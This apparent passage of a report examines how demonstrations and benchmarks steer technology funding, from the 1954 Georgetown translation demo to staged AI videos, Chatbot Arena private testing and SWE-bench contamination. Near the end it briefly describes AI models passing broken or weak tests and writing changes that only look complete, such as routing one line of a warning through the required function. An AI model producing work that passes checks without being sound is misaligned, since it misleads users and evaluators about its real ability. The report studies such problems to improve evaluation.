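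Two other factors could explain the support for machine translation. Dostert had worked for the CIA's wartime predecessor and was a good friend of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, so he might have won support without a demonstration. The government also badly wanted to read Soviet science. Gordin's *The dostoevsky machine in Georgetown* places the project within the political pressures of the Cold War. The demonstration probably helped make machine translation respectable, but it didn't create the demand.

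### What the money built

By the autumn of 1956 Georgetown had a project with more than twenty researchers, who concentrated on Russian texts in organic chemistry, the main subject of the demonstration. According to Hutchins, the group examined the 1954 codes for a few months before giving up on that approach, and by January 1957 four teams were trying different ones. Dostert's account at the time, however, describes one team as still extending the 1954 technique. Either way, the researchers were now required to translate Russian science by computer, as promised, but were free to choose how.

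The tests also became fairer. The material at a 1958 demonstration included two articles that the research staff had never seen, according to a CIA document, and chemists judged the translations favourably for intelligibility and completeness. Borel told Congress that by 1960 the project had processed about 500,000 words of organic chemistry and 200,000 of physics.

The best evidence that the demonstration steered research concerns computer aids for human translators, a simpler technology that got little attention. Hutchins argues that the demonstration led many researchers to assume they should aim for high-quality automatic translation, and that these aids seemed unimportant by comparison. Yet in an experiment by a German military translation agency in the 1960s, translators who had a computer-made list of the technical terms in a text made a third fewer errors than those without it, who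 took 66% longer on average. Looking words up in a stored dictionary was also the easiest part of what the 1954 program did.

But nobody knows how much work the aids would have received otherwise. The CIA, Georgetown's main sponsor, told Congress that since 1951 it had wanted a usable product, even if its translations were far from perfect. If researchers aimed higher, their own ambitions may explain it better than pressure from their sponsors.

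### The 1966 inspection

In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had all been funding machine translation, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to review it. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" that was useful without human editing, and that none was in immediate prospect.

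ALPAC based its case mainly on cost and on tests with readers. Readers of unedited machine translations in physics worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, editors had to correct it, which made the process more expensive and slightly slower than ordinary translation. The Air Force's machine-aided translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from human contractors. ALPAC also found no shortage of translators. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's research, agreed that unedited machine translation served no useful purpose at the time.

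ALPAC printed parts of a Russian article on space biology as translated by four recent systems. In a list of laboratory animals, one system, essentially Georgetown's, translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets" and left the word for rats in Russian. ALPAC then printed eleven sentences translated by the 1954 system, including "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine", and observed that the older samples were more readable.

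Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this comparison was unfair. The 1954 program only had to handle sentences its makers had prepared for it, whereas the later systems worked on an unprepared article, and two of them were still experimental. The comparison is indeed worthless as a measure of progress, since a harder test can make a better system look worse. But ALPAC did know that the early sentences were special, since it described them as "simple, or selected, text" and called such results "deceptively encouraging". The passage is sound as a warning about demonstrations, and the conclusions about cost and comprehension don't depend on it.

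ALPAC's best-known figure is the "some $20 million" that the government had spent on machine translation and closely related subjects in ten years. The grants it lists add up to $19.8 million, but Hutchins thinks that American research on machine translation itself may have received only $12 million to $13 million. The list includes about $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's $9.6 million went on computer equipment. ALPAC acknowledged that each sponsor had decided for itself what to count. Neither total should be treated as the price of one misleading demonstration, since Georgetown's share was about $1.7 million and the Air Force was by far the largest sponsor.

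People also tend to exaggerate the ALPAC report's effect. Large-scale funding in the United States did end for about two decades, and Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still at work. But Georgetown's funding had stopped in 1963 and Harvard's project had ended in 1964, both before the report, while the University of Texas continued until 1975. Sponsors were already losing patience before the report, but they had paid for several years beyond the date by which Dostert had expected success, so missing the forecast did not end the funding quickly.

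### Engelbart's demonstration, 1968

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave a 90-minute demonstration at a computer conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. He used a mouse to edit text on a screen, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared document with colleagues about 30 miles away who appeared by video. He had prepared the examples, which included a shopping list, but his laboratory's staff used the system for their daily work and already knew that it could do more than the examples showed.

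Most of the money came before the demonstration. The Defense Department's research agency, then called ARPA, had supported Engelbart for years, as had NASA and the Air Force. ARPA kept funding the work into the 1970s but eventually lost interest, and in 1977 the institute sold the system to a company called Tymshare.

Other organisations turned parts of Engelbart's system into successful products. Several of his staff moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which built a personal computer with a mouse in 1973. Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse and on-screen windows to a mass market in 1984, sixteen years after the demonstration. Manufacturers did not adopt the one-handed chord keyboard that Engelbart used alongside the mouse, and for decades most also neglected the tools for group work that he cared about most.

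In this case, the demonstration seems to have shown accurately what the technology could do, but its maker had little control over what others built. It is hard to say how much the demonstration contributed to that later work, because the engineers who changed jobs took their knowledge with them and would have had it without the demonstration.

### The desert races, 2004 and 2005

The same agency, by then called DARPA, set up a very different demonstration. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, and DARPA offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. It published the rules in advance, chose the course itself, and gave the teams the exact route only about two hours before the start. Nobody could steer a vehicle once it had set off.

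In March 2004, fifteen vehicles started on a 142-mile course. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went farthest, a little over seven miles, and nobody won the $1 million prize. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, on a new 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours.

The public failure therefore did not end the funding. It may have helped that DARPA paid only for success, which left the prize unspent after the first race, and that everyone could see how far each vehicle had got. The 2005 result was more convincing because the teams passed a test that they had recently failed and had not designed themselves. The race still left out most of what a taxi has to handle, such as pedestrians and city traffic.

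Google hired the leader of the Stanford team, Sebastian Thrun, and other race veterans for a driverless-car project that began in 2009 and later became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020, fifteen years after the Stanford victory. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The military missed its 2015 target by a wide margin. An investor who expected robot taxis after watching the 2005 race would have been right, but too early for most venture funds, which have to return their investors' money in about ten years.

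### Watson, 2011

In February 2011 an IBM system called Watson beat two former champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. IBM had spent about four years building it. The programme's writers wrote the clues, and Watson's developers hadn't seen them, so this was a much fairer test than the one in 1954. The day after the final broadcast, IBM announced a project to adapt Watson to medicine, so it must have planned the move before the public reacted to the victory.

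IBM paid for much of what followed, and hospitals also paid. IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data and software. It worked with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York to develop a product that recommended cancer treatments. A University of Texas audit found in 2016 that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on a separate system and shelved it before doctors had used it to treat patients. The audit assessed contracts and spending, not whether the system worked. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from the Sloan Kettering product. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

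The quiz fairly tested the system's ability to answer quiz clues, which have short answers already written down that a judge can check in seconds. Cancer treatment recommendations are harder to judge because specialists often disagree about the best treatment, medical records are incomplete, and it can take years to learn whether a recommendation helped. Test material from outsiders stops a developer from tailoring a system to questions it has already seen, but it can't show that the system will succeed at a different task, as IBM's promise in medicine required.

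Of the four cases, Watson is also the most similar to today's AI development, because IBM had shareholders to impress. IBM's choice of medicine looks like steering, since it put people and money into one use of the technology ahead of others. But hospitals were a large market with an obvious need, and IBM might have chosen them even if Watson had never appeared on television.

### What four famous cases can show

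These cases can disprove some general claims. Watson shows that a real success under fair conditions can be followed by a disappointing product, and the 2004 race shows that sponsors sometimes pay again after a very public failure. Georgetown's long wait for a grant shows that a demonstration can make front-page news without quickly bringing in money.

These cases can't show how often demonstrations have such consequences, because people tend to remember the ones that did. Suppose that out of 100 demonstrations, ten lead to a major programme and 90 lead to nothing much. If historians remember nine of the ten and only one of the 90, then nine out of ten famous demonstrations will have had a major sequel, although the true rate was one in ten. People's memory of what came after the races is selective in the same way. They now think of Waymo rather than Argo AI, which shut down in 2022. Argo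 AI's co-founder Bryan Salesky had worked on the winning vehicle in DARPA's next race, in 2007.

A fairer study would start with a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every system shown at one year's computer conferences, and follow them all. It would also need similar projects that never gave a demonstration. If those had won funding just as often, the demonstrations would have made no difference. MIT's 1954 grant funded one such project, but one is too few to estimate a rate.

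The sponsors in these cases were also mostly government agencies or companies spending their own money. A venture fund can hope to sell its shares at a profit while a technology is still unfinished, but the CIA could gain from machine translation only if someone produced readable English. The agency therefore had a stronger reason to look past a good demonstration, so its caution in the 1950s may be a poor guide to how investors behave.

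## Observation: how AI demonstrations are staged

Some sociologists have attended demonstrations and interviewed the people who give them, so they have seen the preparation as well as the performance. Historians usually have only press reports and old records. Most of the sociologists' fieldwork concerns ordinary software, and much of it predates today's AI models. But anyone demonstrating an AI system also has to make something new understandable to strangers in a few minutes.

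### A play about using software

Wally Smith, who studies how people interact with computers, interviewed experienced demonstrators who presented software to large organisations. In 2009 Smith described their work as a "theatre of use", in which the presenter acts out how somebody would work with the system. For example, a presenter selling insurance software might play a clerk processing an invented customer's flood claim, which the real software then approves for payment.

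Smith borrowed the idea of a frame from the sociologist Erving Goffman. A frame is people's sense of what kind of activity is going on. Two men exchanging punches may be fighting or rehearsing a film scene, and a passer-by who chooses the wrong frame will misunderstand the punches. People at a software demonstration use several frames at once, because they are watching a story about a clerk, a test of a program and a sales pitch. They know that the customer is invented and don't mind. But if the payment goes through in two seconds, they may not know whether the real program is that fast or the speed is part of the story. Demonstrators told Smith about simulated functions, and about routes through a program that happened to work well.

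Researchers in AI were discussing these problems long before. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, wrote a memo of practical advice. Newell (1975), in *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, listed five purposes: to prove a claim, explain a system, show off the quality of the research group, entertain, and educate. He also distinguished three kinds of fake:

- In a pure fake, the system appears to be running live, but the audience is watching stored or edited output from an earlier run.
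- In a recapitulation fake, the system does run live, but nothing happens that the presenter could not have printed out beforehand.
- In a support fake, the presenter simulates part of the system's surroundings so that the part of interest can run.

Newell thought there were often legitimate reasons to fake something, but that researchers should clearly say so during the demonstration. Some of his other advice is harder to reconcile with openness. He told researchers to use a frozen, thoroughly tested version of the system, but to look casual and spontaneous, as if they were just sitting down to work. A visitor could easily conclude that the system always works that well.

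### Who attends, and what they want

The sociologist Claude Rosental attended a one-day technology summit in Jerusalem in 2020 and described it in *TECH*, edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023). The organiser, which Rosental calls Promptinvest, invests in start-ups and sells shares in funds that do the same. More than 23,000 people registered, including 1,200 entrepreneurs, 470 venture capitalists and representatives of 600 multinational companies. Promptinvest hoped some of these companies would become partners or co-investors.

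The organisers scheduled over 1,000 one-to-one meetings in advance. Many other conversations began at stands where start-ups showed their products working, and people there exchanged contacts, information and ideas. Investors used the demonstrations to help decide where to invest. Journalists wanted striking pictures, and politicians wanted people to associate them with progress. Promptinvest itself wanted to show that it chose good companies.

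The audience at one session, "Demo Theater", got popcorn. The founder of a company that Rosental calls Serenity presented a Wi-Fi box that worked as a radar and used machine learning to recognise people's movements. He introduced a young-looking actor as an 80-year-old called John. The actor walked to a sofa, sat down, got up and fell over. A red dot on a screen followed him, and another screen showed an alert to his son and a call for an ambulance. The scene took about three minutes of the eleven-minute presentation. Afterwards the founder suggested other uses, including home security and counting the people in front of a television for advertisers.

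So a single fall was meant to interest several kinds of buyer. But a care home would need to know how often the box misses a real fall, or calls an ambulance for someone who has only dropped heavily onto the sofa, and one rehearsed fall can't show that. Rosental doesn't report whether anyone invested in Serenity afterwards.

*An Ethnography of the Pitch* describes a 2015 "Demo Day" at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme for new companies, where founders presented to an exclusive group of leading investors. At a similar Israeli programme, communications coaches helped entrepreneurs prepare for such an event by repeatedly revising their pitches, using a template built around a problem and its solution, according to *Se préparer à la journée de démonstration d'un accélérateur de start-ups* (2024). Rosental (2019), in *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos*, studied two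 demonstrations, one at MIT's Media Lab and one at a Silicon Valley software firm, and stressed how costly they were to prepare. Preparing a demonstration affects development even if no investor expresses a preference, because it takes engineers' time away from other work.

### What developers learn from showing a prototype

Developers can also learn from the people who watch a demonstration. Suchman, Blomberg and Trigg argued in *Working Artefacts* (2002) that a successful prototype connects developers' interests with the daily work of the people who would use the product. It has to be familiar enough to understand, yet recognisably new. Suchman later added in *Prototyping Prototyping* that a good prototype can be used to tell different stories to users, fellow researchers and financial sponsors.

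*Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes a study of a law firm by three researchers who had worked together at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A lawyer at the firm, "M", kept hundreds of model contracts in a filing cabinet for himself and his colleagues to reuse. The researchers scanned 862 of his documents, about a quarter of the cabinet, and built a prototype that could search them. They left it in his office for over two weeks with a video camera, which M used to record requests and complaints as well as his work.

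The researchers then showed video clips from the firm to Xerox's product developers. In one, another lawyer criticised the words the program used to label groups of documents. Search programs ignore very common words such as "and", but at this firm "corporation" and "agreement" were just as useless for telling documents apart. The developers saw at once that lawyers would need to edit the list of ignored words, and one proposed a separate list for each collection. Discussions like this led them to add or change several features in their product plan.

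Here people changed what they planned to build because of a clip they had watched. But the clip showed a user explaining what was wrong, which an investor at a staged demonstration is unlikely to see. The product plan had also influenced the research beforehand, since the researchers turned to this side of the firm's work after the developers decided to include text search in their next product.

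### Five choices that make a demonstration unlike ordinary use

Presenters can choose easy or convenient inputs. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an AI agent that writes software, with a video of it doing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Carl Brown, a software engineer, compared the video with the job posting. The customer had wanted instructions for running an image-recognition model on a rented Amazon server, but Cognition had given Devin a simpler request that left out the server. Brown also pointed out that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

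People staging a demonstration can also try many times and show the best result. OpenAI promoted its video generator, Sora, with short films by artists, including *Air Head*, about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, one of its makers, told the visual-effects site fxguide that they had generated perhaps 300 times as much footage as they used. If a system succeeds at a task one time in five, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The failed attempts may not matter much to a film director, who expects to throw most footage away, but someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight needs the first attempt to work.

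Sora's testers also had limited control over what the public saw. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024) recount in *(Un)Stable Diffusions* that in November 2024 a group of testers leaked access to the model and accused OpenAI of "corporate artwashing". The testers complained that they needed OpenAI's approval before sharing anything they had made with Sora.

Editing can change what the system appears to do. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk with someone while watching them draw a duck and play games. Google had given the model still images from the footage, with written prompts. In one scene the model appeared to recognise rock-paper-scissors from hand movements, but Google's blog post showed that it had received three pictures of a hand together, with a hint that this was a game. The video's description said that delays and answers had been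 shortened, but did not mention the written prompts. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like.

By Newell's definition this was a pure fake, even though the model had produced the answers. A separate blog post would not have satisfied his rule that fakery should be disclosed in the demonstration itself. Newell mentioned a film about HEARSAY-I, an early speech-recognition program, in which every sequence that looked like a single run really was one.

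Hidden human help is harder to detect, because a product that relies on it can still work when the audience tests it. Nate, a shopping app, was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on almost any website, and its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Saniger with securities and wire fraud. They alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines had completed purchases by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, brought a civil case over the same conduct. An indictment does not prove these allegations, but if they are true, an investor could have picked any product, bought it through the app and received it without learning anything about the AI.

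Newell described an honest version of this arrangement, in which people do the parts of the work that a program under development can't do yet, and do less as it improves. He asked when such a system could be called operational. For investors in Nate, the answer would have determined how much each sale cost the company and whether it could grow without hiring more people.

Presenters can also leave out failures. In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a car driving itself to the company's headquarters. The video opened with text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified in 2022 that the company had mapped the route in advance and that drivers had intervened in test runs. A test car had also hit a fence in Tesla's car park during an attempt to show it parking itself. Elluswamy said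 the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy at the time.

The testimony came from a lawsuit over a driver's death in a 2018 crash. Tesla settled the suit in April 2024, just before trial. In a separate case about Tesla's advertising, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found in December 2025 that the company had misled buyers about Autopilot. The department dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's licences in February 2026, after the company stopped using the Autopilot name in its California marketing.

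Even an honest, unedited demonstration gives little information about reliability. If a system fails once in every 20 uses, 95% of people who watch a single run will see no failure, while someone who uses it 100 times can expect about five failures. Sam Altman, quoted by McKelvey and colleagues, has said that people are impressed by a first AI demonstration and notice the weaknesses after a hundred uses.

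A public release such as ChatGPT's in 2022 removes much of the presenter's control, since users choose their own inputs and can repeat them. McKelvey and colleagues count such launches as demonstrations, and argue that the public takes part without gaining any power because a closed laboratory has already decided what to build. They seem right that the laboratory makes the first decisions, but millions of users can find and publish failures that the developer missed, which gives the developer a reason to change the next version.

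### A result that outsiders can check

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each worth $1 million. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

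A computer checked the proof by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement it checked is the one they care about, but they can read that statement and run the check themselves. Editing and hidden human help can't make an invalid proof pass, and a proof that passes is valid no matter how many attempts failed first. Few other demonstrations offer this assurance, although outsiders can sometimes reproduce benchmark scores.

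OpenAI still chose what to display. It picked a famous problem whose answer a computer could verify, and proved blowup in the version that allows an outside force. On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without an outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). OpenAI also chose the budget. If every agent ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work in total, which would take a single agent about a century. The proof doesn't show how many other problems a similar effort had failed to solve, or how well the same agents would do at work whose results no program can check.

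The proof also can't settle a dispute about credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The theorem is true either way, but people who treat the proof as a demonstration of what AI can do unaided need to know where the method came from, because inventing a method and carrying one out are different abilities.

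### From persuading an audience to choosing what to build

Fieldworkers have good evidence of how presenters try to persuade people, but much less evidence of how well they succeed. An investor who meets a founder at a stand may already have read the company's accounts and spoken to its customers. To isolate the demonstration's effect, researchers could show half of a group of investors an edited video and the other half all the attempts it was edited from, then ask each investor what the company is worth. They could also check whether a company's share price falls after a failed demonstration.

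The fieldwork that comes closest to showing demonstrations steering development took place inside an organisation. In *Demo or Die*, Johri (2016) observed a research laboratory where innovators built their picture of the audience into their inventions. Products they could personalise were more likely to win support from colleagues. If a laboratory keeps the projects that win support, it may gradually accumulate ones that are easy to show. But customers may also like personalised products, so the same projects might have survived without demonstrations.

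Sometimes a company builds the demonstration separately from the product. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) describe designing one for SunSoft's NEO software, primarily as a marketing tool. Such work takes designers' time but need not change the product.

Repeated demonstrations could have a stronger effect. Newell warned that sponsors who return every year may see no progress in a long project even when there has been plenty, and advised researchers to show the older version for comparison. Following this advice changes only how a laboratory presents its work. But a laboratory might instead drop slow work in favour of something that will look different by the next visit, in which case the demonstrations would be steering its research. The audience could see equally impressive progress in both cases.

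Tesla released its 2016 video as it announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, so it had chosen that direction before the public saw the video. It also began selling "Full Self-Driving Capability" in advance, and kept working on it for years after missing its first deadlines. The promise–requirement cycle would predict this persistence, but so would a belief that driverless cars would be very profitable.

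In May 2024, five months after the criticised video, Google came closer to what it had staged when it showed Project Astra, an assistant that could talk about live video. Google said it had filmed the footage in real time and in single takes. It brought similar features to phones in 2025. The criticised video may have committed Google to building such an assistant, or it may have illustrated something the company already meant to build. Telling which would require Google's plans from before December 2023.

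## Audits: whether developers build for benchmarks

A benchmark score can serve the same purpose as a demonstration without an event. It remains public long after launch day, anyone can compare it with a rival's score, and a founder can quote it to investors in one sentence. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems, is one of the benchmarks that AI companies "love to list in their model releases".

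A developer has less control over a benchmark than over a demo video, because it can't change the tasks or edit out the failures. But the developer often chooses which scores to publish, which version of a model to enter and how to run the test. Auditors can check some of these choices from outside.

### Three ways to raise a score

A developer can raise a benchmark score through training data. If the benchmark's own questions and answers get into the data, which researchers call contamination, the model may just remember them. The developer can also add similar questions or give more weight to data of the same general kind. This may improve a real ability, though perhaps a narrow one.

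Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions, each slightly better at different things. It can test them all on the benchmark and release the one with the highest score. The benchmark then affects which model the public gets, even if nobody considered the benchmark earlier.

Benchmark scores also depend on the model's settings during the test. Many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer, which can change their scores greatly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on simple questions that it had to answer correctly every time. It scored 8.0% with reasoning turned off and 44.7% at a high setting. Both scores are legitimate, but a customer who uses the cheaper setting won't get the performance measured at the high one.

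### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena, then estimates a strength π for each model, such that model A beats model B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). It converts the strengths into points, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests with the other model.

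In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 to look for unreleased models that developers were testing under aliases. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from universities. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for image tasks. Developers could keep the scores of rejected versions private.

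Private testing helps a developer even if all its versions are equally good. Votes are a sample, so some versions will score higher by luck, and the developer can publish the one with the highest score. The team, many of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, tested this by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

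LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is only noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that developers can select results that benefit from noise. LMArena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent results for its simulation of private testing, reporting a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten versions in another. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

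The margins of about 20 points in the experiment with identical copies imply that chance typically moves a score by about ten points. By a rough estimate, the best of 27 identical versions would then score about 20 points too high on average, and the excess would shrink with more votes. This advantage is modest and temporary, but it is enough to pass several models in a crowded part of the ranking.

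Real differences between versions do not fade in this way, and the two sides disagree about whether selecting for them is bad. LMArena's operators said that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" was "a positive thing", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That is reasonable if Arena voters want the same things as other users. Singh and colleagues tested how far the benefits carry over by training three copies of a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. More Arena data raised the win rate against a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. It did not improve scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

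LMArena replies that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment is not evidence of how people would vote. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which could learn to write answers that the automatic judge rates higher than people would. The experiment shows that a developer could tune a model to this kind of request, but not that any developer did.

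The sides also dispute whether the Arena treats developers equally. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. They also counted 205 models that the operators had effectively retired, though the official list had only 47. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every developer. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Both sides have a stake, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it.

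There is better evidence that Meta built a model for the Arena. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reprinted in Willison 2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version separately. Meta had put work into a version for display, much as SunSoft had built a demonstration separately from its product. That work may have changed little in the model that customers received.

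### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 500 problems from SWE-bench. Each problem comes from a real bug or feature request in a public software project. The model receives the description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

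In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination.

Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if it used another name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

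The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems that OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room to measure further improvement.

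OpenAI began to suspect contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the problem description did not require but that was added in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini did so once when given only the problem's ID number.

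This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but weak evidence that developers had added them to the training data to raise scores. The problems come from public code that developers commonly use for training, so the models could have seen the answers by accident. Even then, the score is misleading to investors, who can't tell how much of an increase reflects better programming.

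OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair.

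Even a sound test may leave out much of what programmers care about. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI contributions to three projects, according to The Decoder. METR adjusted for variation in maintainers' decisions. It also cautioned that the result does not show a basic limit on the AI systems' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work in response to criticism, as a human programmer would.

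### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The number of attempts can also change a score greatly. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts, then over k attempts it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k.

| Attempts | 30% model: at least one success | 30% model: success every time | 90% model: at least one success | 90% model: success every time |
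|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% | 99% | 81% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 10 | 97% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 35% |

A developer that gives a model ten attempts at each task could truthfully report that it solved 97% of a benchmark, even if each attempt had only a 30% chance of success. As with the Sora film, the failures matter less to a user who can recognise and discard them.

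Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7% of questions correctly on a single try. The formula predicts at least one success in four tries on 99% of questions, but the model achieved this on only 83.6%.

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed the exam to measure consistency. It has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family tests one skill with different names, details or layouts. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. For each family, the researchers calculated the chance that 16 answers, four drawn at random for each question, would all be correct.

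The consistency score penalizes a single mistake heavily. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, its single-try score is 96%. But the question with the mistake has five right answers out of six, and only five of the 15 ways to draw four of those six answers leave out the wrong one. The consistency score for the whole family is therefore 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. If its errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. Instead, it got a few questions wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions they always got wrong and the rest from questions they sometimes got wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points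 behind Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency, so a buyer who looked only at the usual single-try score would miss most of the difference.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had answered incorrectly. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, without calculators or other aids, but they did not take the 16-answer test.

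### When the target is a useful one

Training for a benchmark does no harm if a higher score requires better work. Cognition, the start-up behind the Devin video, tried to build such a benchmark for programming. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. A change scores zero if it has any fault for which the maintainer would reject it. Otherwise its score also depends on qualities such as readability. The model must also write tests that fail on the original code, since a test that passes there has not detected the problem.

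In one task, models had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 often sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user would see the right text, but any later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer would notice this problem, though ordinary tests would miss it. Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, 34.3% on the hundred hardest tasks.

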